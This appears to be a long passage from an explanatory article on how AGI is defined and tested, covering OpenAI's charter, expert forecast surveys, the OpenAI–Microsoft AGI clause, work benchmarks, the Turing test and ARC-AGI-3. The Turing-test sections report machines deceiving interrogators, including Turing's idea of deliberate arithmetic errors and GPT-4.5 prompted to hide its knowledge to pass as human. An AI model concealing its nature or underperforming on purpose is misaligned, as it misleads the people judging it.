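The charter's phrase "highly autonomous" rules out a system that works well only while somebody steers it. A program that prepares a company's tax return, but needs an accountant to correct it every ten minutes, saves a lot of labour but doesn't take over the accountant's work. The charter sets no minimum level of autonomy. *The OpenAI Mission*, by OpenAI founders Brockman and Sutskever, instead uses "automated systems", which would also describe payroll software. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy. A machine that answered any question better than any expert, but did nothing unless asked, would meet that definition but probably not the charter's.

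Under the charter, a machine that exactly matched people at everything would not be AGI, because "outperform" means doing better. Other writers often count matching people as enough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI by work "at or above human level" and describes its definition as similar to the charter's. The charter's bar also depends on whether performance includes cost. A machine translation slightly worse than a professional's, at a hundredth of the price, would win much of the market, but few readers of novels would say that it outperformed the translator.

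Whether a machine can do "most" economically valuable work depends on whether work is measured by tasks, hours or wages. Suppose all paid work consists of 100 kinds of task, and a machine does 60 of them better than people. Those 60, mostly routine tasks such as data entry and stock checks, take up 55% of working hours but earn only 30% of wages.

| Unit | Share of work the machine does better | Is it AGI? |
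|---|---|---|
| Kinds of task | 60% | Yes |
| Hours | 55% | Yes |
| Wages | 30% | No |

The phrase "economically valuable" suggests that work should be measured in wages. Counting kinds of task has the same weakness as counting abilities, because the result depends on how an author divides them. If an author splits data entry into five kinds, a machine that can do data entry gets five passes instead of one.

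But wages change when machines take over the work. Suppose the machine does its 60 kinds of task for a tenth of what people charged, and nobody buys more of them. Work that used to cost $30 of every $100 spent now costs $3 of every $73. The machine's share of economically valuable work falls from 30% to about 4%, even though it is as capable as before. A definition can avoid this by using the prices of a fixed year, but then a machine could qualify by doing the work of an economy that no longer exists. Two centuries ago, for example, most people worked on farms, and machinery now does much of that work far better than they could.

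Some valuable work is unpaid, such as a parent looking after a child, though a nanny earns a wage for doing the same things. The charter also makes no exception for physical work, although people who discuss it usually have office work in mind. If it covers all paid work, the machine has to compete with roofers, nurses and cooks, and software alone will not be enough.

### Nilsson's employment test

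In 2005, well before the charter, Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which machines pass if they can do the jobs that people usually do. The fraction of those jobs they can do measures progress toward human-level AI. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes his description of the test.

Nilsson's lecture slides list sample jobs including meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and roofer's helper. The cleaner and roofer's helper do manual work, so passing the test would require robots. Nilsson required only that machines be able to do the work, whereas under the charter they must do it better than people.

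Nilsson's test counts whole jobs rather than tasks, which makes it harder in another way. A receptionist answers the phone, signs for parcels, calms angry visitors and notices when someone in the waiting room looks ill. A machine that did only the first three well could do most of the tasks but still could not hold the job. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks the employment test as more demanding than earning a university degree as a robot student. That seems right if the machine has to do every job, since a graduate can do only a few of them. But Nilsson also measured progress by the fraction of jobs machines can do, so nobody has to decide in advance what fraction counts as AGI.

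### Transformative AI

Unlike the charter and the employment test, which concern what machines can do, the term "transformative AI" concerns the effects on society. It spread through the work of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. In 2016 the foundation used it for AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

A system does not need human-level breadth to be transformative in this sense. A collection of narrow programs that discovered drugs, designed materials and ran factories might be enough, even if none of them could hold a conversation. Breadth is also not sufficient, because a machine that could do every job would transform nothing if its owners never used it.

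Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, uses the term differently, according to Fletcher and Khan. He proposes an "Economic Turing Test", in which an AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and passes if the employer then hires it. He counts AI as transformative once agents can pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. The machine in the table above would fall short, because its tasks earn only 30% of wages. Mann's definition is closer to the charter's than to the one based on the industrial revolution, since employers could be willing to give agents half of all work for years before actually doing so. The test also relies on what an employer can see during a trial, and some weaknesses, such as failing to learn, may take a year to show.

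Sarma and colleagues distinguish technical capability, operational deployment and societal transformation. They attribute much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differences in which of the three people are forecasting.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

The dates AI researchers forecast in surveys can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of experts about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of existing by about 2040.

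AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, uses Müller and Bostrom's term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but defines it much more strictly. Its HLMI must be able to, unaided, "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", while theirs only had to carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. A later date in an AI Impacts survey therefore doesn't show that researchers had become more pessimistic since Müller and Bostrom's survey.

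AI Impacts also asks about "full automation of labor", the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

The researchers' dates are in the wrong order, with full automation 69 years after HLMI. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than HLMI.

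The definition of full automation requires only that machines "could be built", and the survey's instructions were to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues instead explain the result by the decades firms take to adopt a technology, writing that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. This misreads the question, though some respondents may have misread it in the same way.

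The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, wondered whether respondents expected people to build AI that could do everything better than they could and then leave it idle for generations. Probably none of them did, because each respondent saw only one of the two questions. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey assigns question variants at random, so the two groups should have had much the same opinions about AI, and the gap between their forecasts must come almost entirely from the questions. "Every task" may bring to mind a list of test items, while "any occupation" may make people picture a surgeon or a judge and all that those jobs involve.

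Even with a fixed definition, the answer depends on whether the survey names a year and asks for the probability or names a probability and asks for the year. Sarma and colleagues estimate that this framing changes the answer by ten to fifteen years. Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, addresses the larger gap between the answers about tasks and those about occupations by combining them into one forecast. That is sensible if both questions are meant to ask the same thing, and better than quoting 2047 alone, as many people do. However, the combined forecast doesn't show which wording the respondents understood correctly.

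AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the date for HLMI had moved to 2042 and the date for full automation to 2098.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 2060 | 2164 | About 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 (published 2026) | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

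The gap is closing, but according to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why it is so large. They think the different definitions and ways of asking contribute. The respondents answered in December 2024, so the new dates do not reflect progress made in 2025 and 2026. About 10% of the people invited replied, and the analysis covered 1,580 researchers after those invited by mistake were removed. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found people to invite.

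### The 90th-percentile professional

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction). The definition in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* settles much of what the charter leaves open. AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

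- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that they perform, judged by human performance in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The fixed year keeps the human standard from changing, and the definition explicitly excludes physical work. Because it covers every other occupation, there is no need to choose between counting by hours and counting by pay. The cost limit is generous. A system three times as expensive as a person could count as AGI under this definition but not as HLMI, which has to be cheaper than people. The bar is very high in most other respects, since a system that beat 90% of professionals in all but one office occupation would not qualify.

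The survey ran in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047. Without that assumption, the year by which the experts saw a 50% chance would be roughly 2057.

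The question is also about what panel members will agree on, which could lag behind the facts. Questions of this type are easy to misread. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanks the institute for correcting such a misreading in one of its earlier reports.

The same panel rated AI on a scale that compares technologies by their effect on society. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI would rank at least as high as agriculture by 2040. Their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance of it by 2039. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different kinds of average, but it suggests that many experts expect AI to be transformative before it meets this definition of AGI.

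These forecasts may well be too late. The panel also predicted METR's time horizon, here the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours in May. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. Experts did somewhat better, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

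Forecasts for a narrower milestone, AI fully automating AI research, give much earlier dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), Mowshowitz put the chance of this happening in 2027 not far below 50%. Someone could accept that estimate and still expect AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it to take years longer, because that definition requires AI to beat the best lawyers, architects and administrators as well.

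Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions. But people can also interpret the same wording differently. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of Anthropic's staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought AI would be capable of at least 80% of "their current work" by 2030. Part of this gap is surely a difference of opinion about AI, since 91% of the staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by then. The rest may come from the phrase "their current work", which at Anthropic mostly means work on computers, while many US workers drive, build, cook or look after patients.

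### AGI as a contract term

Forecasters can use a loose definition of AGI, but a contract that moves billions of dollars needs someone to decide when its condition is met. OpenAI and Microsoft tried to base their partnership on such a condition for almost seven years. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording across announcements.

In July 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, so Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI. The only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI stood to gain if AGI was declared early and Microsoft if it was declared late, but neither could use the charter to prove its case.

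In December 2024 The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement used a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. People usually shorten this to "$100 billion in profits", but the test required only the ability to earn that money, so the parties could have disagreed about whether OpenAI had met it before it made any profit.

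Fletcher and Khan ask whether the AI itself would have to create the new value or whether ordinary product revenue would count. If revenue is enough, they argue, the test measures only how long OpenAI takes to earn the money, perhaps ten years. They also think such a threshold can reward delay and vagueness about what the systems can do.

The next version, which OpenAI (2025) announced in October of that year, sent the question to an independent panel of experts, who would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Several things depended on the verdict:

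- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI.

A panel would decide whether AGI had been reached, but its members would still have needed a definition to apply. The companies were already relying less on one. Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before any declaration, its models would be subject to limits on computing power, which engineers can measure.

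In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition had not changed, but new terms on 27 April made it irrelevant. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI pays it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both concluded that the clause no longer had any effect. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived with GPT-6 Astra, the payments were therefore unaffected, whereas a year earlier the claim could have started a dispute over them.

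The term failed because it was vague and there had never been a case of AGI to help interpret it. Courts apply vague words like "reasonable" every day, but they have many earlier cases to guide them. The companies replaced the term with dates and sums of money because they could settle those without agreeing on whether a machine was AGI.

According to Fletcher and Khan, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 and two of its successors had already achieved a form of AGI. This claim is hard to defend under the wording of OpenAI's charter, since those models needed constant direction and did most professional work worse than professionals.

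### Tests of paid work

Several research teams now directly measure how well AI does paid work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on over 60,000 ratings that experienced workers gave AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect 88% to 97% success on most text-based tasks by 2030.

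That falls well short of the charter's standard, even though it looks like "most". The sample contains only tasks that a language model could attempt, which leaves out physical work. The forecast for 2030 is for work of "minimally sufficient quality", which rarely outperforms a professional's.

Success on single tasks is also weak evidence that a system can work autonomously. A working week of 37.5 hours contains 25 tasks of an hour and a half. If a system has to get all of them right without help, and its failures are independent, a 70% success rate per task gives it about a 1 in 7,500 chance of a faultless week (0.7²⁵). The chance is about 4% at 88% success per task and about 47% at 97%. This standard is too strict, because real workers also make mistakes and usually have time to fix them, but the calculation shows why a system can pass most tasks and still need supervision.

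OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark relevant to the charter's definition of AGI, covers 44 occupations, chosen largely because they account for a lot of wages in the biggest sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals compare an AI's finished work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. When GDPval was released in September 2025, they judged the best model's work to be as good as the expert's or better in just under half of the comparisons.

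A month later, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game development. The best agent produced work that a client would accept on 2.5% of the projects.

Much stronger systems have come out since then, so neither number describes the AI of late 2026, but the gap between them is more informative. In GDPval, the system gets a clear brief and the files it needs, and professionals judge a single piece of work. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index take longer, often involve several kinds of file, and can be useless to the client if one part is broken. They also include more visual work, which accounts for some of the gap. In the charter's terms, a high GDPval score is evidence that a system can "outperform" humans at "economically valuable" work, but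 showing that it is "highly autonomous" requires a test more like the Remote Labor Index.

Mertens and colleagues also found that AI improves gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. If that continues, a machine will satisfy the different readings of "most" one after another, and there will be no particular day on which it becomes AGI.

### Whether earning power measures intelligence

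Critics object that money is a poor guide to intelligence, partly because use can lag far behind ability. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* calls this lag the "capability overhang" and reports that a typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much of its "thinking power" as a typical user. If AGI depended on sales or adoption, a model could become AGI because its customers had been trained to use it, even if the model itself had not changed.

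This is a good objection to the $100 billion test, and it is why transformative AI is better kept as a separate term. It doesn't apply to the charter, which requires only that a system be able to outperform people, so a machine that could do this for most paid work would qualify even if nobody had bought it. The economic part of the definition only specifies which tasks count, and its advantage is that it selects tasks that people outside AI research wanted done.

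Pay is still an odd way to weight those tasks. A tax lawyer earns more than a care worker partly because few people have the qualification, and calming a frightened patient may be much harder for a machine than finding a deduction. Weighting by pay makes sense for estimating how much income is at risk, but not for measuring how intelligent the machine is.

A deeper problem is that the charter's plural "systems" could include a thousand specialised programs, each trained at great expense for one occupation. Together they might outperform people at most paid work, though none could learn a new job. Chollet would credit them with a great deal of skill from their training but very little intelligence. Defenders of the economic definition can answer that work keeps changing. New products, laws and software would soon give every program unfamiliar tasks, and the collection would fall behind unless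 it learned them about as readily as people do. This reply is convincing only if the machines must stay ahead for years without being retrained. The charter doesn't specify whether they must, or whether a single good result on today's jobs is enough.

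## Tests proposed for human-level performance

Anyone who applies the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter has to judge what "most" work means and whether a machine outperforms people at it. Some researchers have tried to avoid such judgments by proposing a test, or a short list of tests, that a machine either passes or fails. Machines have now done very well on two of the best-known tests, Alan Turing's conversation test and a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3, but neither result settled whether AGI had arrived.

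### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In most later versions, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

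Typing hides voices and faces but still lets the interrogator ask about almost anything. In Turing's examples, a witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, finds a checkmate, and adds 34,957 to 70,764. The witness takes about 30 seconds to add the numbers and gets an answer that is wrong by 100. Turing explains that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would reveal what it is.

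Turing thought that success in the imitation game would be enough reason to say that a machine thinks. He thought failure would prove little, because a machine might think very differently from us. He argued that we cannot observe other people's thoughts either, and that instead of arguing about it we follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Searle's critics later used much the same reasoning in the other-minds reply.

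Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. He did not propose this figure as a threshold for passing the test.

### The 2025 result

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen began with a simpler version of the test, in which each participant talked for five minutes to one partner, human or machine. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

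Turing's version of the test is probably harder for the machine, because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used that version with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each interrogator messaged a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes and then said which was human. Participants took turns as interrogator and human witness, and the analysis covered 1,023 games.

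GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B each played with two prompts. The plain prompt contained instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human and some background, such as recent news. The persona prompt added the character of a 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture, usually writes fewer than five words and doesn't claim to know much. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. ELIZA and the older GPT-4o with the plain prompt served as baselines.

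| System | Interrogators chose the machine as the human | Interrogators identified the person correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa with persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa, plain prompt | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 21% | 79% |

In a Turing test, both groups of participants judged GPT-4.5 to be human more often than the real people when it was prompted to adopt a persona. For LLaMa with the persona, only the participants recruited online did so. Without the persona, neither model passed reliably.

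Turing's 70% would be a weak pass mark. In the last column, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa meet it even with the plain prompt, and ELIZA misses it by only seven points.

A result of 73% is also odd for a test of whether people can tell a machine from a human, because interrogators who couldn't would judge the machine to be the human about half the time. These interrogators noticed some difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Most made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Some judged ELIZA to be the human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude.

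In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, not knowing something was one of the best signs that a witness was human. The winning prompt accordingly told GPT-4.5 not to show wide knowledge, although most definitions of AGI require it. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems, which is no longer the same as intelligence.

They still regard the pass as genuine, arguing that superficial tricks can't be the whole explanation because in every game the machine had to seem more human than an actual person. This is only partly convincing, because if interrogators have a mistaken idea of how an AI talks, a machine can win by not matching it.

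The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages, hardly enough to show whether a system can plan or learn anything new. Jones and Bergen suggest longer games, expert interrogators and rewards for correct answers. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* calls the original Turing test "defunct", and *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" to replace it.

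### Coffee, college, money and ten tasks

Other proposed tests require the machine to do something more useful than pass for a person. Nilsson's employment test is one, and the table lists four more.

| Test | What the machine has to do | Main abilities it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee test (Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple) | Enter an average American home and make coffee | Perception, handling objects, common sense in an unfamiliar place |
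| Robot college student (Goertzel) | Enrol at a university, take the same classes as people and earn a degree | Learning many subjects from ordinary teaching |
| Money test (Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of DeepMind) | Turn $100,000 into $1 million | Planning and acting over a long period |
| Ten tasks (Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage) | Do at least eight of ten difficult tasks | Comprehension, accuracy, originality |

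Robots have done parts of the coffee test. In January 2024 the company Figure AI showed a humanoid robot that had learned from videos to use a coffee machine. In 2025 researchers at the University of Edinburgh demonstrated a robotic arm that makes coffee from verbal instructions while its surroundings change. Wozniak's full test is harder because the robot must first find the machine, the coffee and a mug in a house it has never seen.

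Language models can pass degree-level exams without attending a class, but this isn't the same as passing the college test. A student who passes an exam has probably learned the subject during the course, whereas a model may have learned it in training. The model's result is therefore weak evidence that it could learn a new subject from a lecturer.

A machine could pass the money test by luck. If it put the whole $100,000 on one fair bet that paid ten times the stake, it would have a one in ten chance of reaching $1 million. If 20 companies each tried this with a machine that could do nothing else, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). An examiner would need to see the same system succeed several times, by legal means.

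Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, and Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote their list for a bet at the end of 2024 about what AI could do by the end of 2027. It includes following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. Three of the ten tasks are far beyond most people: writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. A machine that does eight of the ten must do at least one of these three, which puts the bar closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal AGI.

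### Metaculus's bundles of tests

Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, has two well-known questions about AGI. Each requires a single system to pass four tests, so that the question can eventually be settled.

| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A text-only Turing test, at the standard for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former annual contest | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which interrogators try hard to expose the machine |
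| Language or knowledge | 90% on puzzles about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | An average of 90% on exam questions across many subjects, and at least 75% in each |
| Mathematics or programming | The 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% of interview-level programming problems solved at the first attempt |
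| Game or physical task | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Using a robot to assemble a detailed model car from instructions |
| Forecast on 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Requiring one system to pass every test rules out a collection of narrow programs, but it also means that a single awkward condition can delay the result. Developers train language models on much of the web, which very probably includes more than ten SAT exams, so a model could solve the mathematics easily and still not qualify. The August 2028 date is therefore partly a forecast of when somebody will run the tests under the stated conditions. The model car requirement is probably a large part of why the other question has a later date.

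### ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the third version of the puzzles Chollet built to test his idea of intelligence as efficient learning. In the first two versions, the test-taker saw a few examples of a pattern and had to produce the next picture. The third version consists of 135 small video games, most of them private so that developers can't train on them.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In one game, the player moves through a maze with guards and patrols, and has to discover what they do and how to win. The games are turn-based and contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols such as door keys, so reading and quick reflexes don't help. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

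A system scores well by finishing levels in few actions. Its score for a level is

S = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the system takes and h is the human baseline, the median number taken by the people who completed that level. A system that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. There is a small bonus for beating the baseline, subject to a cap. Only moves in the game count, so the system can think for as long as it likes between them.

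Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. If a system matches people on level 1, takes twice as many actions as they do on level 2 and never finishes level 3, it scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) / 15, or 10%, for the game. The overall score is the average over all games.

ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that some people solved each one. The human baseline also leaves out players who gave up on a level. A typical person would therefore probably score well below 100%, and a system that scores 100% has matched the people who succeeded.

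When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. If every game had five levels, a system would get that score by completing only the easy opening level in about four of the 55 games used to test commercial models, as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for the next models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

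### Two harnesses and three numbers

At first, ARC Prize did not allow special harnesses in its official results. Researchers at Duke University had built one using three of the public games. On one other game, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another the model still scored 0%. ARC Prize concluded that results with such harnesses mostly reflect how well their makers' ideas suit a game.

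In July OpenAI objected that the official ARC-AGI-3 setup lowered its models' scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the two settings. One kept the model's reasoning from one turn to the next, and the other, called compaction, condensed a long history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general-purpose settings available to every developer who uses a model, but still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark.

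ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. The Standard harness keeps only the notes a model chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter harness lets the model use its maker's features for preserving hidden reasoning and condensing the history. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores with both, at several settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
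|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Many reports quote a comparison between Astra and people that comes from the Provider Adapter run at max effort, which scored 98.6%. In that run, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These figures do not apply to the runs that scored 62.7% and 99.9%.

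Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the scores came from different harnesses. TNW noted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Sol was tested with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, about eight times Sol's score.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft of OpenAI's announcement listed a score of 98.6%, while the published version listed 99.9%. Two Stanford researchers attributed such changes to companies rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to find the best score. Both scores appear in ARC Prize's results, so OpenAI seems to have replaced the max-effort score with the higher one. The choice of setting makes little difference with the Provider Adapter, since every setting scored above 96%.

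The Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies' models, because they all work under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter is probably closer to how people work, since they remember what they were thinking a moment ago without writing it down. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

The 99.9% run also cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, which is about 27 times the roughly $13 ARC Prize paid its human testers for each game they attempted. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI allows only five times the human cost, though it concerns paid work.

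ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games. It now says Astra has passed human parity on this measure but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world situations. ARC Prize says it made clear at launch that a saturated score would not prove AGI.

Scores also call for caution because a model may have been trained for the test. While solving an earlier ARC puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' usual colour code without having been given it, so its training very probably included ARC data. A developer could also generate thousands of games similar to ARC-AGI-3 and train on those. ARC Prize tries to discount such gains, but outsiders can't tell from a score how much practice went into it. This matters because, by Chollet's definition, a system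 that needs more practice to reach the same skill is less intelligent.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) reports an official score of 16.53 on hidden games in ARC Prize's public competition. Entries must run without internet access and finish within nine hours, so they can't call a model like Astra. The score is therefore little evidence of how the best systems would do, but it suggests that the games are still hard for systems that competitors can run themselves.

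### Astra against the older tests

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the company's suggestion about Astra and AGI at the launch on 3 September. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, then announced that "AGI has arrived". Neither named a definition or a test. A week after the launch, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assessed Astra against the tests researchers had proposed.

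Of the tests described here, Astra has a direct result on ARC-AGI-3. For the Turing and Lovelace tests, the AGI Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace test requires a machine to produce something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. This made sense for programs that people wrote rule by rule, but designers of a large neural network can rarely trace why it produced a particular sentence, so almost any output might count.

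Evidence from earlier models is a weak substitute for testing Astra. In Jones and Bergen's study, GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test with one prompt but not reliably with another, and GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA. A pass therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested, and a more capable successor might be worse at passing as human.

Nobody has directly tested Astra on several other abilities that the AGI Society considers relevant. The coffee test needs a robot, and no system could have earned a degree in the week between Astra's launch and the comparison. OpenAI reports uneven scores on newer benchmarks, with 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest mathematics problems, 72.6% on a computer-use test, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers multi-step business tasks.

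Astra's record is poorest on the ten tasks. In a post that a physics forum copied under the title *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. Astra may have come close on one, which calls for converting arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check. OpenAI says it used Astra to do this for one proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal OpenAI model produced the proof, so the AGI Society warns against counting the proof as Astra's achievement.

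### Narrow test or moved bar

After each of these results, some people said the test had been too narrow, and others said the critics had moved the bar. The AI researcher Toby Walsh took the first view of ARC-AGI-3, telling Information Age in *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that it measures one specific part of AGI and that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* takes the second view, saying that Marcus helped develop the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues and then shifted the debate to his ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence.

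Forrester is right that some of the tasks are too hard for a test of human-level ability. But Marcus and Brundage wrote the list at the end of 2024, before either Astra or the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues appeared, so Marcus didn't invent the tasks in response to Astra.

Dates are also useful for checking other accusations of moving the bar. Philosophers were already objecting in the 1960s that people are poor judges in the Turing test because they see intelligence in simple programs, so a critic who repeats the objection now hasn't moved the bar. Someone who accepted the test until 2025 and then rejected it has, but may have had a good reason, since few people could have guessed that a machine would pass by hiding its knowledge. ARC Prize had also stated the limits of what a pass would prove before its test was passed, though it did change its rules on harnesses in a way that helped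 Astra.

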